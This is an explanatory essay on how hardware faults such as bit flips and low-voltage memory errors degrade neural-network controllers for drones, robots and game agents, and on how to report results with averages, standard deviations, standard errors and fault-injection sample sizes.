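# Measuring and reporting how hardware faults degrade neural-network controllers: average reward, its spread and the number of test episodes

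## Controllers, hardware faults and test episodes

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network that steers a machine such as a drone, a robot arm or a simulated vehicle. The network is a long list of numbers (its weights) stored in a memory chip, plus a processor that multiplies and adds them. Both the memory and the processor can fail. A particle strike can flip a stored bit, and a manufacturing defect can leave one stuck at 0 or 1. Engineers also accept some errors when they lower a chip's supply voltage to save battery power. The machine then runs a slightly different network from the one its designers trained. A drone, for example, may fly as well as before, take a detour, or hit a wall. To estimate the damage, engineers deliberately introduce errors into a controller, run it many times, and compare the results with error-free runs. They usually publish an average, sometimes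 with a measure of spread. Whether these figures are enough depends on how the faults affect individual runs.

### From observation to return

A controller works in a loop. At each time step, sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image. The network turns the observation into an action, the action moves the machine, and the next observation reflects the move. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a network learns by trial and error, researchers call the mapping from observations to actions a policy and score every step with a number called the reward. *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) studied a typical example, a small drone that must reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Its network estimates how much reward will follow each of 25 possible actions, and the drone uses these estimates to choose among them.

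An episode is one complete run of the task, from a start state to an end or a time limit. The limit can be generous. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, tested an agent that gathers and crafts items in the video game Minecraft, and they counted a task as failed only after 12,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode of T steps:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

During training, researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) define the return this way in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, and setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum of rewards. They follow a common test procedure, in which they pause learning at intervals, run the current policy for 10 episodes and record the average return. Other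 studies score each episode as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the success rate is also an average.

Returns vary between episodes even on fault-free hardware, because start positions, obstacles and chance events differ. Xie and colleagues repeat every trial at least 100 times for this reason.

### Faults in the computer, the joints and the sensors

The phrase "hardware fault" has two meanings in this literature. Schoepp and colleagues use it for damage to the robot's body and sensors. They restricted one hip of a simulated four-legged robot to 5 degrees of movement either way and halved the length of one of its lower legs. On a robot arm, they froze a shoulder sensor's reading at −1.5 radians.

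Hardware faults also degrade vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked the joints of a simulated arm one at a time. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4% over the seven joints. At least at first, the network still issued reasonable commands, but the arm could not carry them out, and the mismatch grew as the arm drifted into positions that were not in the training data. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) interfered with the arm's cameras instead. Freezing the wrist camera at the start of the episode left the network computing correctly on an outdated image, and the same model's success rate fell from 95.3% to zero.

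Here, a hardware fault means an error in the memory or circuits that store or compute the network, while the robot's cameras and joints still work. This distinction affects measurement because a robot with a locked joint may be physically unable to do the task, so no controller could recover all of the lost performance. For example, π0.5 never succeeded with one particular joint locked. A robot with a few corrupted weights is still physically able to match its fault-free baseline, which is the same controller's result under the same conditions with no fault injected.

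*Airbus annonce des mesures de précaution concernant la flotte A320* (Dagouret, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the A320 family's flight controls, and asked airlines to install software or hardware protection immediately. *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) describes research on solar storms and aircraft electronics that cites the A320 grounding as proof of the danger. Neither account involves a neural network, but a network's weights are also stored data, so they could be corrupted too.

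### Permanent, transient and voltage-induced errors

A permanent fault holds a bit at 0 or 1 regardless of what the processor writes there. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) points out that such a bit causes an error only when it should hold the opposite value. The same defective cell can therefore cause errors in one network but not in another.

A transient fault flips a bit without permanently damaging the circuit. A flip in an intermediate result lasts only until the processor computes the next action, whereas a flip in a stored weight affects every action until the weight is rewritten.

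Low supply voltage produces errors that fit neither description neatly. Power consumption falls with the square of the voltage, so a lower voltage is attractive on a battery-powered machine. But manufacturing leaves memory cells slightly different from one another, and below some minimum voltage the weakest begin to fail. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements from real memory chips in which the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. The cells that fail at a given voltage mostly also fail at lower ones, along with additional cells. The pattern of failing cells stays the same on a given chip at a given voltage, but differs between chips of the same design. Wan and colleagues stress that these errors persist through repeated reads and writes, so repeating the calculation does not remove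 them. Raising the voltage does, so the errors are not quite permanent either.

Researchers model these cells in different ways. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* classifies low-voltage faults as stuck bits, whereas Stutz and colleagues assume that a faulty cell always flips the bit it holds. The later *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) separates the probability that a cell is faulty from the probability that a faulty cell gives a wrong value when the processor uses it, and sets the second to 1 as a worst case. The choice of model affects how many bits are wrong. If zeros and ones are equally common and cells stick at either value equally often, about half the stuck cells already hold the right bit, so a 1% rate of stuck cells makes roughly 0.5% of bits wrong.

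Low voltage also slows the arithmetic circuits, so some results arrive too late for the chip's clock and the processor reads a wrong value. Xie and colleagues study these transient computing errors. They set memory faults aside because, they argue, error-correcting codes (spare bits from which the chip can reconstruct a damaged word) deal with them effectively. Wan and colleagues doubt that for low-voltage memory, where one word can contain several bad bits. Each position is reasonable at some error rates. Common codes repair one wrong bit per word, and Stutz and colleagues calculate that when 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more wrong bits. When 0.01% of bits are wrong, the same calculation gives about one word in 50,000.

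### Bit error rate, fault map and fault injection

The bit error rate, p, is the share of stored bits that are wrong. A fault map is a particular set of wrong bit positions, such as those on one chip. The drone network in *BERRY* occupies about 1.1 megabytes, or about 8.8 million bits, so a rate of 0.01% means about 880 wrong bits and a rate of 1% means about 88,000. An enormous number of different fault maps have the same rate.

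Some bit flips do much more harm than others, although each adds one to the count of wrong bits. Controllers on small chips commonly store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −127 and 127, which the chip scales to the range the network needs. For example, if 127 stands for 1.0, a weight stored as 5 has a value of 0.039. Flipping its lowest bit changes the stored number to 4 and the value to 0.031, which will hardly affect the network's output. Flipping its top bit changes the stored number to −123 and the value to −0.97.

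Most studies inject faults in simulation, because it is cheap and the experimenter controls every bit. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) distinguishes simulation from tests on reprogrammable prototype chips and on finished commercial chips, and states that fault rates from the prototypes do not apply directly to the finished product.

Injecting errors before a run suits faults that stay in place. In the procedure of Stutz and colleagues, the experimenter converts the trained weights to whole numbers, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every bit, and flips each bit whose draw is no greater than p, the bit error rate. The experimenter then converts the damaged numbers back into weights and runs the network on them. Keeping the same draws while raising p adds new errors to the old ones, as lowering the voltage does on a real chip. Each pattern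 of flipped bits, or fault map, gives the controller a slightly wrong network that stays the same for the whole episode. Wan and colleagues test 500 fault maps for each case in their drone study. With conventional training, the drone's average success rate is 88.4% without errors, 84.0% at a bit error rate of 0.01%, 69.2% at 0.1% and 33% at 1%.

Injecting faults during a run suits transient errors. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, call this dynamic injection and call injection before the run static. Xie and colleagues flip random bits in the results of the network's matrix multiplications while the Minecraft agent plays. The agent uses a large language model to plan the task and a smaller controller to pick each action. Errors in the planner ruin performance at a rate near 2 × 10⁻⁸, while errors in the controller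 do so only at about 10⁻⁴, a rate several thousand times higher.

Their explanation lies mostly in the control loop. The planner issues one instruction that governs many steps, so a bad instruction can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. The controller chooses a new action at every step, so an error is confined to that step and later actions can correct it. Often several actions would have worked equally well anyway. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. A wrong action while the agent is searching for a tree shifts its path a little, but a wrong action during chopping can break the sequence and make the whole task fail. A persistent error in the weights is still present when the controller tries to recover, so an error rate of 10⁻⁴ in stored weights is a different test from the same rate in freshly computed results.

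### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose an engineer runs n episodes under faults and obtains the returns x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The sample mean is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The sample standard deviation measures how far individual returns typically lie from that mean:

s = √[ ((x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / (n − 1) ]

The divisor is n − 1 because the deviations start from the sample's own mean, which sits a little closer to the data than the true mean does; dividing by n would make the spread look too small. The standard error estimates how far the sample mean itself may be from the true one:

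SE = s / √n

In an invented example, five episodes have returns of 480, 500, 470, 490 and 60. Their mean is 2,000 / 5 = 400. The deviations from the mean are 80, 100, 70, 90 and −340, and their squares add up to 145,000. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 36,250, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 190. The standard error is 190 / √5, or about 85.

People easily confuse the last two figures. The standard deviation measures how much the controller's reward varies between episodes, so more testing estimates it more precisely but does not make it shrink. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the estimated average reward, and it halves when the number of episodes quadruples, provided the episodes are independent.

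### Two invented controllers

In a hypothetical example, two controllers, A and B, fly the same drone. Returns in the task range from 0 to 500, and both controllers average 490 on fault-free hardware.

Under faults, controller A's returns are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of about 400 and a standard deviation of 25, so about 95% of its episodes return between 350 and 450. It could be a drone that still reaches its destination but flies clumsily and arrives late.

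B behaves quite differently. In 80% of episodes it returns 490, as if nothing had happened. In the other 20% it returns 40, which one can picture as a crash soon after take-off. Its mean is

0.8 × 490 + 0.2 × 40 = 392 + 8 = 400

and its standard deviation is

√(0.8 × 90² + 0.2 × 360²) = √32,400 = 180

because the good episodes lie 90 points above the mean and the bad ones 360 points below it. B never actually produces a return near 400.

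Controllers A and B have both lost 90 points on average. An operator who flies thousands of cheap parcels and replaces broken drones might not care which one is on board, but someone standing under the flight path would. What should an engineer who has tested both controllers report?

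## The case for reporting the average over many faults

The engineer could publish a single figure, the average result over many injected faults, and there are good arguments for doing so. Researchers did this in the drone and Minecraft studies described above, but those studies share an author, Zishen Wan of the Georgia Institute of Technology, so they may reflect one group's habits more than a settled rule.

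### The goal of training

Reinforcement learning has an explicit goal, and that goal is itself an average. In their 2021 study of navigation, Wan and colleagues write it as the expected discounted return. For a policy π,

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over start positions and chance events, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest V. Hardware faults add one more chance event, the fault map, so it is natural to average over fault maps as well. The drop from the fault-free V then measures how much of the benefit of training the faults have destroyed.

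Hardening a controller against faults can also aim for good average performance across intact and damaged networks. Wan and colleagues do this in *BERRY* by calculating two corrections to the weights at every training step, one from the intact network and one from a copy with random bit errors, and applying both.

Decision theory supplies a more general argument. If the reward for each outcome reflects how good or bad that outcome is, the average return already takes crashes into account. An engineer who thinks the average gives crashes too little weight should increase the crash penalty and recalculate the average, rather than switch to another statistic.

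The case for reporting average reward assumes that the reward measures how well the controller does its job, but rewards are often designed to help a network learn. In the 2021 study, training maximised a reward that encouraged the drone to keep away from obstacles. The researchers then judged the trained drone by how far it flew before a collision, and reported the average of that distance rather than of the reward.

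Averages are also easy to combine. If a share w₁ of a fleet has average result m₁, a share w₂ has m₂, and so on, the fleet's average is

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

A fleet's average is the weighted average of its groups' averages, whatever the distribution of results within each group. For example, the ordinary drone controller in *BERRY* succeeds in 84.0% of flights at a bit error rate of 0.01% and in 69.2% at 0.1%. A fleet with three quarters of its drones at the lower rate and one quarter at the higher would succeed in 0.75 × 84.0 + 0.25 × 69.2 = 80.3% of flights. Combining the groups' standard deviations requires an extra term for the distance between their averages, and the groups' 5th percentiles alone are not enough to calculate the fleet's 5th percentile.

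### Measuring the task instead of the network's output

An engineer can test a damaged network without flying a drone hundreds of times, by showing the same recorded images to the intact and damaged networks and measuring how far apart their outputs are. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the damaged network's actions never move the machine. In a closed-loop test, the machine carries out the actions, and each one affects what the network sees next.

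Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured both the change in action and the success rate for models that control a simulated robot arm. In one model, OpenVLA, three wrong bits changed the commanded action by an average of 0.105 per step, and the success rate fell from 88% to zero (no successes in 50 attempts). In another, π0, three wrong bits caused a larger change, 0.363. Yet π0 with 30 wrong bits still succeeded about half as often as the intact model, and its success rate fell to zero only with about 100 wrong bits.

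The contrast looks larger in the raw numbers than it is, because π0's normal actions are larger. The typical size of an action is 0.169 for this version of OpenVLA and 0.638 for π0, so the changes are about 62% and 57% of the typical size. On that scale, the two networks' outputs were damaged almost equally, and the open-loop test still did not indicate that one network would fail every time while the other would tolerate many more errors.

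Gao and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's collapse to small errors that build up over roughly 200 steps. A controller can also correct its mistakes, as the Minecraft agent did while searching for a tree. An open-loop test misses both effects.

These bits were selected to do harm, so the results do not estimate the damage from chance faults. When the researchers flipped 300 randomly chosen bits of OpenVLA, success averaged 90.0% over five such selections, about the same as with no faults. An average over random fault maps would almost never include the three harmful bits. That is reasonable if the concern is radiation or low voltage, which cause faults regardless of how much harm each one does.

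### From 1,000 grid-world trials to 500 fault maps

The 2021 study by Wan and colleagues began with a very small task in which an agent on a grid moves up, down, left or right from a start cell to a goal and tries to avoid trap cells. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, −1 in a trap and 0 elsewhere. If every episode ends at the goal or in a trap, the average undiscounted return is twice the success rate minus 1, so readers can calculate either figure from the other. The researchers repeated each fault-injection experiment 1,000 times and reported success rates.

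As with the Minecraft controller, they found that a bit flip confined to one step had a negligible effect compared with a flip in memory, which corrupts the whole run. They also found that bits stuck at 1 did much more damage than bits stuck at 0. The network's stored weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 1 was far more likely to be wrong, and it also tended to turn a small weight into a large one.

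The second task used a simulated drone with a front-facing camera in two indoor environments. The drone had no destination and flew until it hit something. The researchers ran each case 100 times and reported mean safe flight, the average distance before a collision. Errors in the input image had the least effect. Transient errors in the weights shortened flights more than transient errors in intermediate results, because the network reuses each weight across the whole image.

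These averages were enough to show which memory most needed protection. They also showed that a simple remedy, making the network skip any weight outside its normal range, doubled the grid-world success rate and let the drone fly 39% further.

Two years later, in *BERRY*, Wan and colleagues compared the conventionally trained drone controller with one hardened by the method described above, using 500 fault maps per case. The table gives average success rates in percent at each bit error rate.

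| Controller | No errors | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| Hardened | 88.8 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 79.2 | 74.8 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the ordinary controller loses 39.8 percentage points and the hardened one 9.6. The researchers report only averages, with no measure of spread.

Omitting the standard deviation may matter little for a success rate. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be if the researchers tested 500 fault maps with one flight each and scored each flight as a success or failure. When every result is 1 or 0 and the average is m, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), so readers can calculate it from the average. They cannot do this for flight distance and flight energy, which the researchers also averaged. One flight per map would also be too few to show how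 much the success rate varies between fault maps.

The average also predicted results on fault patterns from real chips. The researchers tested the hardened controller on patterns measured from two test chips, at two error rates each. On the first chip, it succeeded in 77.2% of flights at an error rate of 0.74%. Linear interpolation between the table's values for 0.5% and 1% gives 77.1%. The other three results are also within half a percentage point of estimates made this way. Two chips are too few to show how much chips differ, and the ordinary controller might have been less predictable.

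### Choosing a voltage

Engineers often want an average because they need it for a further calculation. Wan and colleagues wanted to know how many missions a small drone could complete on one battery charge at each supply voltage. They used the formula

N = SR × E / E′

where SR is the success rate, E the energy in the battery and E′ the average energy of one flight. Their figures imply a battery of about 3,330 joules. At the normal 1 volt, the ordinary controller gives 0.884 × 3,330 / 53.19, or about 55 missions. The hardened controller does best at 77% of the lowest error-free voltage. Its success rate there is still 88.4%, but a flight takes only 44.88 joules, mainly because a cooler chip needs a lighter heatsink and a lighter drone flies faster. The result is about 66 missions. At still lower voltages the drone takes detours and fails more often, and at 64% of the lowest error-free voltage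 it completes only 25.

In this formula, a failed flight only wastes energy. If every failure wrecked the drone, a drone would complete on average 0.884 / 0.116, or about 7.6, missions before being wrecked, at both voltages. Each flight would still save energy, but most of the ten extra missions would be lost because few drones would survive long enough to fly them.

In 2026, Xie and colleagues took a similar approach with their Minecraft agent, combining three protections. A circuit sets any result outside the valid range to zero. Rotating the planner's weights spreads out unusually large values, so one error distorts the rest less. The third protection lowers the controller's voltage when its output doesn't strongly favor one action, since a wrong action then matters less.

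At 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, the unprotected agent almost never completed a task. Averaged over eight tasks, the range check alone restored 71% of the fault-free success rate, and adding the rotation raised this to 97%. When the researchers lowered the voltage as far as they could while preserving success, all three protections saved an average of 40.6% of the computing energy.

They measure task quality by the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials. The average number of steps can mislead, because it would fall if faults made the slowest trials fail, and the agent would then seem faster. Reading it beside the success rate reduces the problem. Their energy figures avoid it because they include failed trials and count each one at its full permitted length. The main results give no standard deviation for the success rate or the number of steps. The researchers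 do discuss how many repeats they need, and their claim can be checked with a standard formula.

### How many faults to inject

Chip engineers faced this problem before anyone tested neural networks this way. A large circuit has too many possible faults to try them all, so they inject a random sample. In *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), Leveugle and colleagues observed that researchers never stated how much confidence to place in published results from such samples, and proposed a way to calculate it. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues later examined how far the method applies to neural networks in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*.

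Suppose there are N possible faults and a share q of them causes a failure. An engineer injects n faults chosen at random and counts the failures. The measured share will usually fall within a margin e of the true one:

e = t × √(q(1 − q)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The first square root is the standard error of a success or failure rate. The second shrinks the margin when the sample covers much of the population, and it reaches zero when the engineer has tried every fault. The constant t sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Solving for n gives the required sample size:

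n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²q(1 − q)))

When N is very large, this becomes

n ≈ t²q(1 − q) / e²

The population size then hardly matters. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, Ruospo and colleagues calculate 16,625 injections for an image-recognition network with 17 million possible faults, and 16,639 for one with 141 million. A controller with thousands of wrong bits has so many possible fault maps that the short formula is enough. The engineer does not know q in advance, but q(1 − q) is largest at 0.5, so using 0.5 never gives too small a sample.

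The formula requires independent trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same probability of failure. Ruospo and colleagues point out that some bits and layers are much more vulnerable than others, so a sample sized for the whole network cannot be used to rank its parts. Only 27 of the 16,625 injections would fall in the first layer of the smaller network. The overall average is still valid, because a fault drawn at random from the whole network has the same chance of causing failure in every trial. Ruospo and colleagues also injected all 17 million faults into the smaller network, which took about 37 days. A sample of about 1.2% of the faults, drawn separately for each bit position in each layer, closely matched the results of injecting them all.

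The next table applies the short formula at 95% confidence. The margins are in percentage points either side of the measured rate.

| True success rate | Margin, 100 repeats | Margin, 500 repeats | Margin, 1,000 repeats | Repeats for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 | about 9,600 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | about 6,100 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 | about 3,500 |
| 97% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | about 1,100 |

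In the 2021 study, Wan and colleagues state that 1,000 repeats can give a 1% margin at 95% confidence in the grid world. That is correct only if the success rate is below about 2.7% or above about 97.3%. An agent with very few errors might reach the upper range, but the margin grows to about 3.1 points when the success rate is near 50%, where faults are turning a good controller into a bad one. That margin is still narrow enough to show that a remedy doubled the success rate.

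The main result in *BERRY* also holds. If each fault map had one flight, the margin of error is about 5.6 points at an error rate of 0.5%, where the gap between the two controllers is 30.6 points. At 0.01%, the margin is 4.3 points and the gap is 4.6, so the evidence that hardening helps at that rate is weak.

Xie and colleagues write that at least 100 repeats guarantee a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 5%. But at a success rate of 90%, a margin of 5 points requires about 140 repeats, and a margin of 3 points about 380. As evidence that 100 are enough, they show the measured success rate settling at around 90% as the number of repeats rises from 20 to 200. These figures are consistent with a running total, which settles partly because each new trial has less weight than the last. Subtracting successive totals gives between 16 and 20 successes in each batch of 20 trials.

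This matters for the claim that the energy savings do not reduce performance. When two success rates near 90% each come from 100 trials, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the agent could have become several points worse without anyone noticing.

The formula for success rates does not apply to an average return or flight distance. The margin for those averages is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual results. If a study reports the mean safe flight distance over 100 runs without s, readers cannot judge how precise that mean is, and more runs would not fix this.

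More repeats also cannot correct an unrealistic fault. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested three ways of protecting image-recognition networks. They first corrupted the registers and arithmetic units of a graphics processor while it ran the networks, then corrupted the same networks' weights directly, with a sample large enough for 95% confidence. The two tests ranked the protections differently. For one network, protection appeared to make almost no difference when the weights were corrupted directly, but in the more realistic test two of the three methods increased the share of faults that led to a wrong answer. Some register faults also crashed the program, whereas corrupting the weights never did. The 95% confidence level does not account for these differences because it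 covers only random sampling error.

### One crash in five flights

The most serious objection is that controllers with the same average can behave very differently, even if the faults are realistic and the campaign is enormous. Controllers A and B both average 400 under faults, although A flies clumsily and B crashes in one flight out of five. After a million test episodes, the engineer would know both averages almost exactly but still could not tell from them which controller crashes.

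A fleet operator who cares only about the total return could reasonably reply that there is no reason to prefer A, because good and bad flights average out. Over 10,000 independent flights, either controller would earn a total of about 4 million. B's individual returns have a standard deviation of 180, but the standard deviation of its total is only 180 × √10,000 = 18,000, which is less than half a percent of that total. The argument would be weaker if a single cause affected many drones at once, because the flights would no longer be independent.

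The operator must also agree with the return assigned to a crash. In the invented task, a crash scores 40 points. If −960 were more appropriate because of the cost of a new drone, B's average would fall to 0.8 × 490 − 0.2 × 960 = 200, and A would be clearly better. An operator who knows how often B crashes can easily make this correction, but it can't be made from the average of 400 alone.

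## The case for adding the standard deviation over episodes

Controllers A and B both have an average return of 400 under faults, but the standard deviation over episodes is 25 for A and 180 for B. An engineer can warn readers that B is erratic by reporting just one more number beside the average, the standard deviation.

Calculating the standard deviation takes little extra work. The engineer must record every return anyway to calculate the average, so no further flights are needed, and any spreadsheet can do the arithmetic. The standard deviation is in the same units as the return, and readers can use it to work out how precise the average is. Over 100 episodes, the average's margin of error is about ±5 for A and ±35 for B.

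The standard deviation over episodes is especially useful to someone who owns a single drone and wants to know how much the next flight's reward may differ from the average. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* makes a similar point about medicine, where the standard deviation may be the best choice because clinicians focus on a single person's performance.

Readers are also more likely to know the standard deviation than the standard error or confidence intervals. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* examined how students explain error bars, the lines that mark spread or uncertainty on a graph. The standard deviation came up in 27% of cases, the standard error in 6% and confidence intervals in 2%. Even so, 27% is too low to call the standard deviation widely understood.

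### Three tests of spiking controllers

Some research on damaged controllers uses spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses. A neuron adds up the pulses that reach it, each weighted by the strength of the connection (the synapse), and fires its own pulse when the total passes a threshold. Engineers build "neuromorphic" chips for these networks.

Dimovska, Johnston and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Size and Resilience of Spiking Neural Networks*, trained spiking neural networks to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for 300 seconds. They took 10 networks optimised only for performance and small size, and in each they flipped the eighth bit of the weight in one to five randomly chosen synapses. They did this 100 times for each number of synapses, which produced 5,000 damaged networks. Of these, 35.3% kept the pole up for less than 50 seconds.

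They then trained networks to withstand this fault. Half of a network's training score came from its own performance, and half from the average performance of five damaged variants, in which each synapse had a 10% chance of a flipped eighth bit. In the final test, they damaged 20 of these hardened networks and 20 ordinary ones 500 times each, which gave 10,000 damaged networks of each kind. They show the balancing times in a histogram and fit bell curves to the networks' resilience scores. The hardened networks' average score is about twice that of the ordinary ones. They print no standard deviation, although fitting a bell curve requires one. Each score describes a whole network, so the width of the curve reflects differences between networks rather than between episodes.

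A bell curve would fit the balancing times themselves poorly. If, to simplify the first test, 35.3% of the damaged networks dropped the pole at once and the rest lasted the full 300 seconds, the mean would be 194 seconds and the standard deviation 143 seconds. A bell curve with those values puts about 23% of the times above 300 seconds, but no run could last that long.

*Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks* (Olin-Ammentorp, Beckmann and colleagues, 2019) used the same task, with a limit of 15,000 time steps, or five minutes, to test whether neurons that fire partly at random cope better with inaccurately stored weights. The researchers trained 92 networks, 26 of them with noisy neurons, and shifted the weights in 10 random directions at each level of damage. They tested each damaged network once if it had no noise and 20 times if it did, keeping the median of the 20 results.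 The networks without noise began to fail when the weights moved by about 2% of their range, while the noisy ones performed well up to about 20%.

In a further test, they gave the weights of one network of each kind the inaccuracy of real resistive memory cells, which store a value as an electrical resistance. They raised the inaccuracy in steps to its full level and sampled performance 100 times at each step. The noise-free network became erratic and its median performance fell, while the noisy network's median stayed at the maximum.

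The researchers show the spread of balancing times in box plots, which mark the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). For the memory cells, they give means and standard deviations, such as 5,610 ohms with a standard deviation of 425. Both choices suit the data, because they model the resistances as a bell curve, whereas balancing times cluster at the 15,000-step limit. But they keep only the median of 20 trials, so the plots leave out some of the spread. A noisy network that dropped the pole immediately in nine of the 20 trials could still have a median of 15,000.

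Urbano, Lanillos and Keemink (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Control with Spikes That Constrain Free Energy*, tested a controller for a simulated drone swarm and scored it by how far the drones strayed from their targets. During one 30-second run they introduced cumulative faults, making the neurons noisier after 6 seconds, randomly altering the connection strengths after 12, silencing 25% of the neurons after 18 and delaying the pulses after 24. The error grew after the silencing, but the drones kept following their targets. The paper reports only a single trace, without a number of repeats or a spread, so the result shows that the controller can survive losing a quarter of its neurons but not how reliably.

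The same researchers do report means and standard deviations when they compare undamaged controllers. With 100 neurons, the squared error was 16,000 ± 200 for their controller and 19,000 ± 2,200 for one built with a general-purpose software package. The number of runs is 20 in the table's caption but 25 in the text.

None of the three studies reports a standard deviation over test episodes under faults, so the case for reporting one has to rest on the statistic's merits rather than on custom.

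### The meaning of "±"

If an engineer tested each of the invented controllers for 30 episodes and measured the standard deviations exactly, they could correctly publish any row of this table.

| What "±" stands for | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 400 ± 25 | 400 ± 180 |
| Standard error | 400 ± 5 | 400 ± 33 |
| 95% confidence interval | 400 ± 9 | 400 ± 67 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √30. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true average if the test were repeated many times. With 30 episodes, it extends about 2.05 standard errors either side of the mean. The more familiar multiplier of 1.96 would give ±64 for B, but it is slightly too small when the standard deviation comes from so few episodes.

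A reader who finds "400 ± 33" for B in one paper and "400 ± 25" for A in another could easily conclude that the two are about equally steady. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns against reading the standard error as variability, because with a large sample the standard error is tiny however much the data vary. This mistake is natural because the standard error is so common. In the journals that *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* surveyed, 77.6% of the papers with bar graphs showed the mean with its standard error, and only 15.3% with the standard deviation.

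Leaving "±" unexplained seems to be less common, at least in manual medicine. *Reporting the standard error of the mean* checked three journals in that field, and in one of them 9 of 189 articles did not define the symbol adequately.

It can be hard to work out afterwards what a ± figure means. In *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints*, a 2013 study of learning on neuromorphic hardware, Friedmann, Frémaux and colleagues trained a simulated network to fire at chosen moments for a reward between 0 and 1. The final reward over 20 runs was 0.54 ± 0.05. They then simulated unwanted drift in the chip's analog circuits and reported that every result stayed within one standard deviation of this baseline. The worst result was 0.45. If 0.05 is the standard deviation, the claim is wrong, because 0.45 is 1.8 standard deviations below the baseline. If 0.05 is the standard error, the claim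 is right, because the standard deviation is 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22.

A paper can prevent confusion between the standard deviation and the standard error by saying which one it reports. Under the checklist reprinted in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), authors should state which of the two an error bar shows and which source of variation it covers. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this well, stating that its "±" is the standard deviation across 20 evaluation tasks and does not cover differences between separately trained networks. *"Mean ± SEM" or "Mean (SD)"?* (2010) recommends dropping the symbol and writing the result in the form "400 (SD 180)".

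Dropping the "±" sign would also avoid implying impossible returns. "400 ± 180" looks like a range from 220 to 580, but the task's maximum return is 500. The same checklist warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values.

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out that a paper may report both the standard deviation, which measures spread, and the confidence interval, which measures precision.

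### Spread rises and then falls

A clearly labelled standard deviation still has a weakness as a measure of consistency, because it depends on how much room the returns have to vary. If every return x lies between 0 and a maximum R, then x² is never larger than R × x. Averaging both sides shows that the mean of x² is at most R × m, where m is the mean return. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean of x² minus m², so

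variance ≤ Rm − m² = m(R − m)

and the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(R − m)). It reaches this limit only when every episode returns either 0 or R, as with success rates, where R = 1. If the lowest possible return is L instead of 0, the limit becomes √((m − L)(R − m)).

With a mean of 400 and a maximum of 500, the standard deviation can be at most √(400 × 100) = 200, so B's 180 is 90% of the limit. The limit is highest when the mean is halfway up the range, and it shrinks to zero at both ends.

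The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect. Controller B returns 490 in a good flight and 40 in a crash, and the share of crashes increases across the table.

| Share of flights that crash | Mean return | Standard deviation | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 490 | 0 | 70 |
| 5% | 468 | 98 | 123 |
| 20% | 400 | 180 | 200 |
| 50% | 265 | 225 | 250 |
| 80% | 130 | 180 | 219 |
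| 95% | 63 | 98 | 165 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 136 |

The standard deviation is the same when B crashes in one flight out of five as when it crashes in four out of five. As the crash rate rises from 50% to 100%, the standard deviation falls steadily to zero, even though the controller is getting worse. An engineer who plotted only the standard deviation against the bit error rate might think the controller had recovered at the highest bit error rates.

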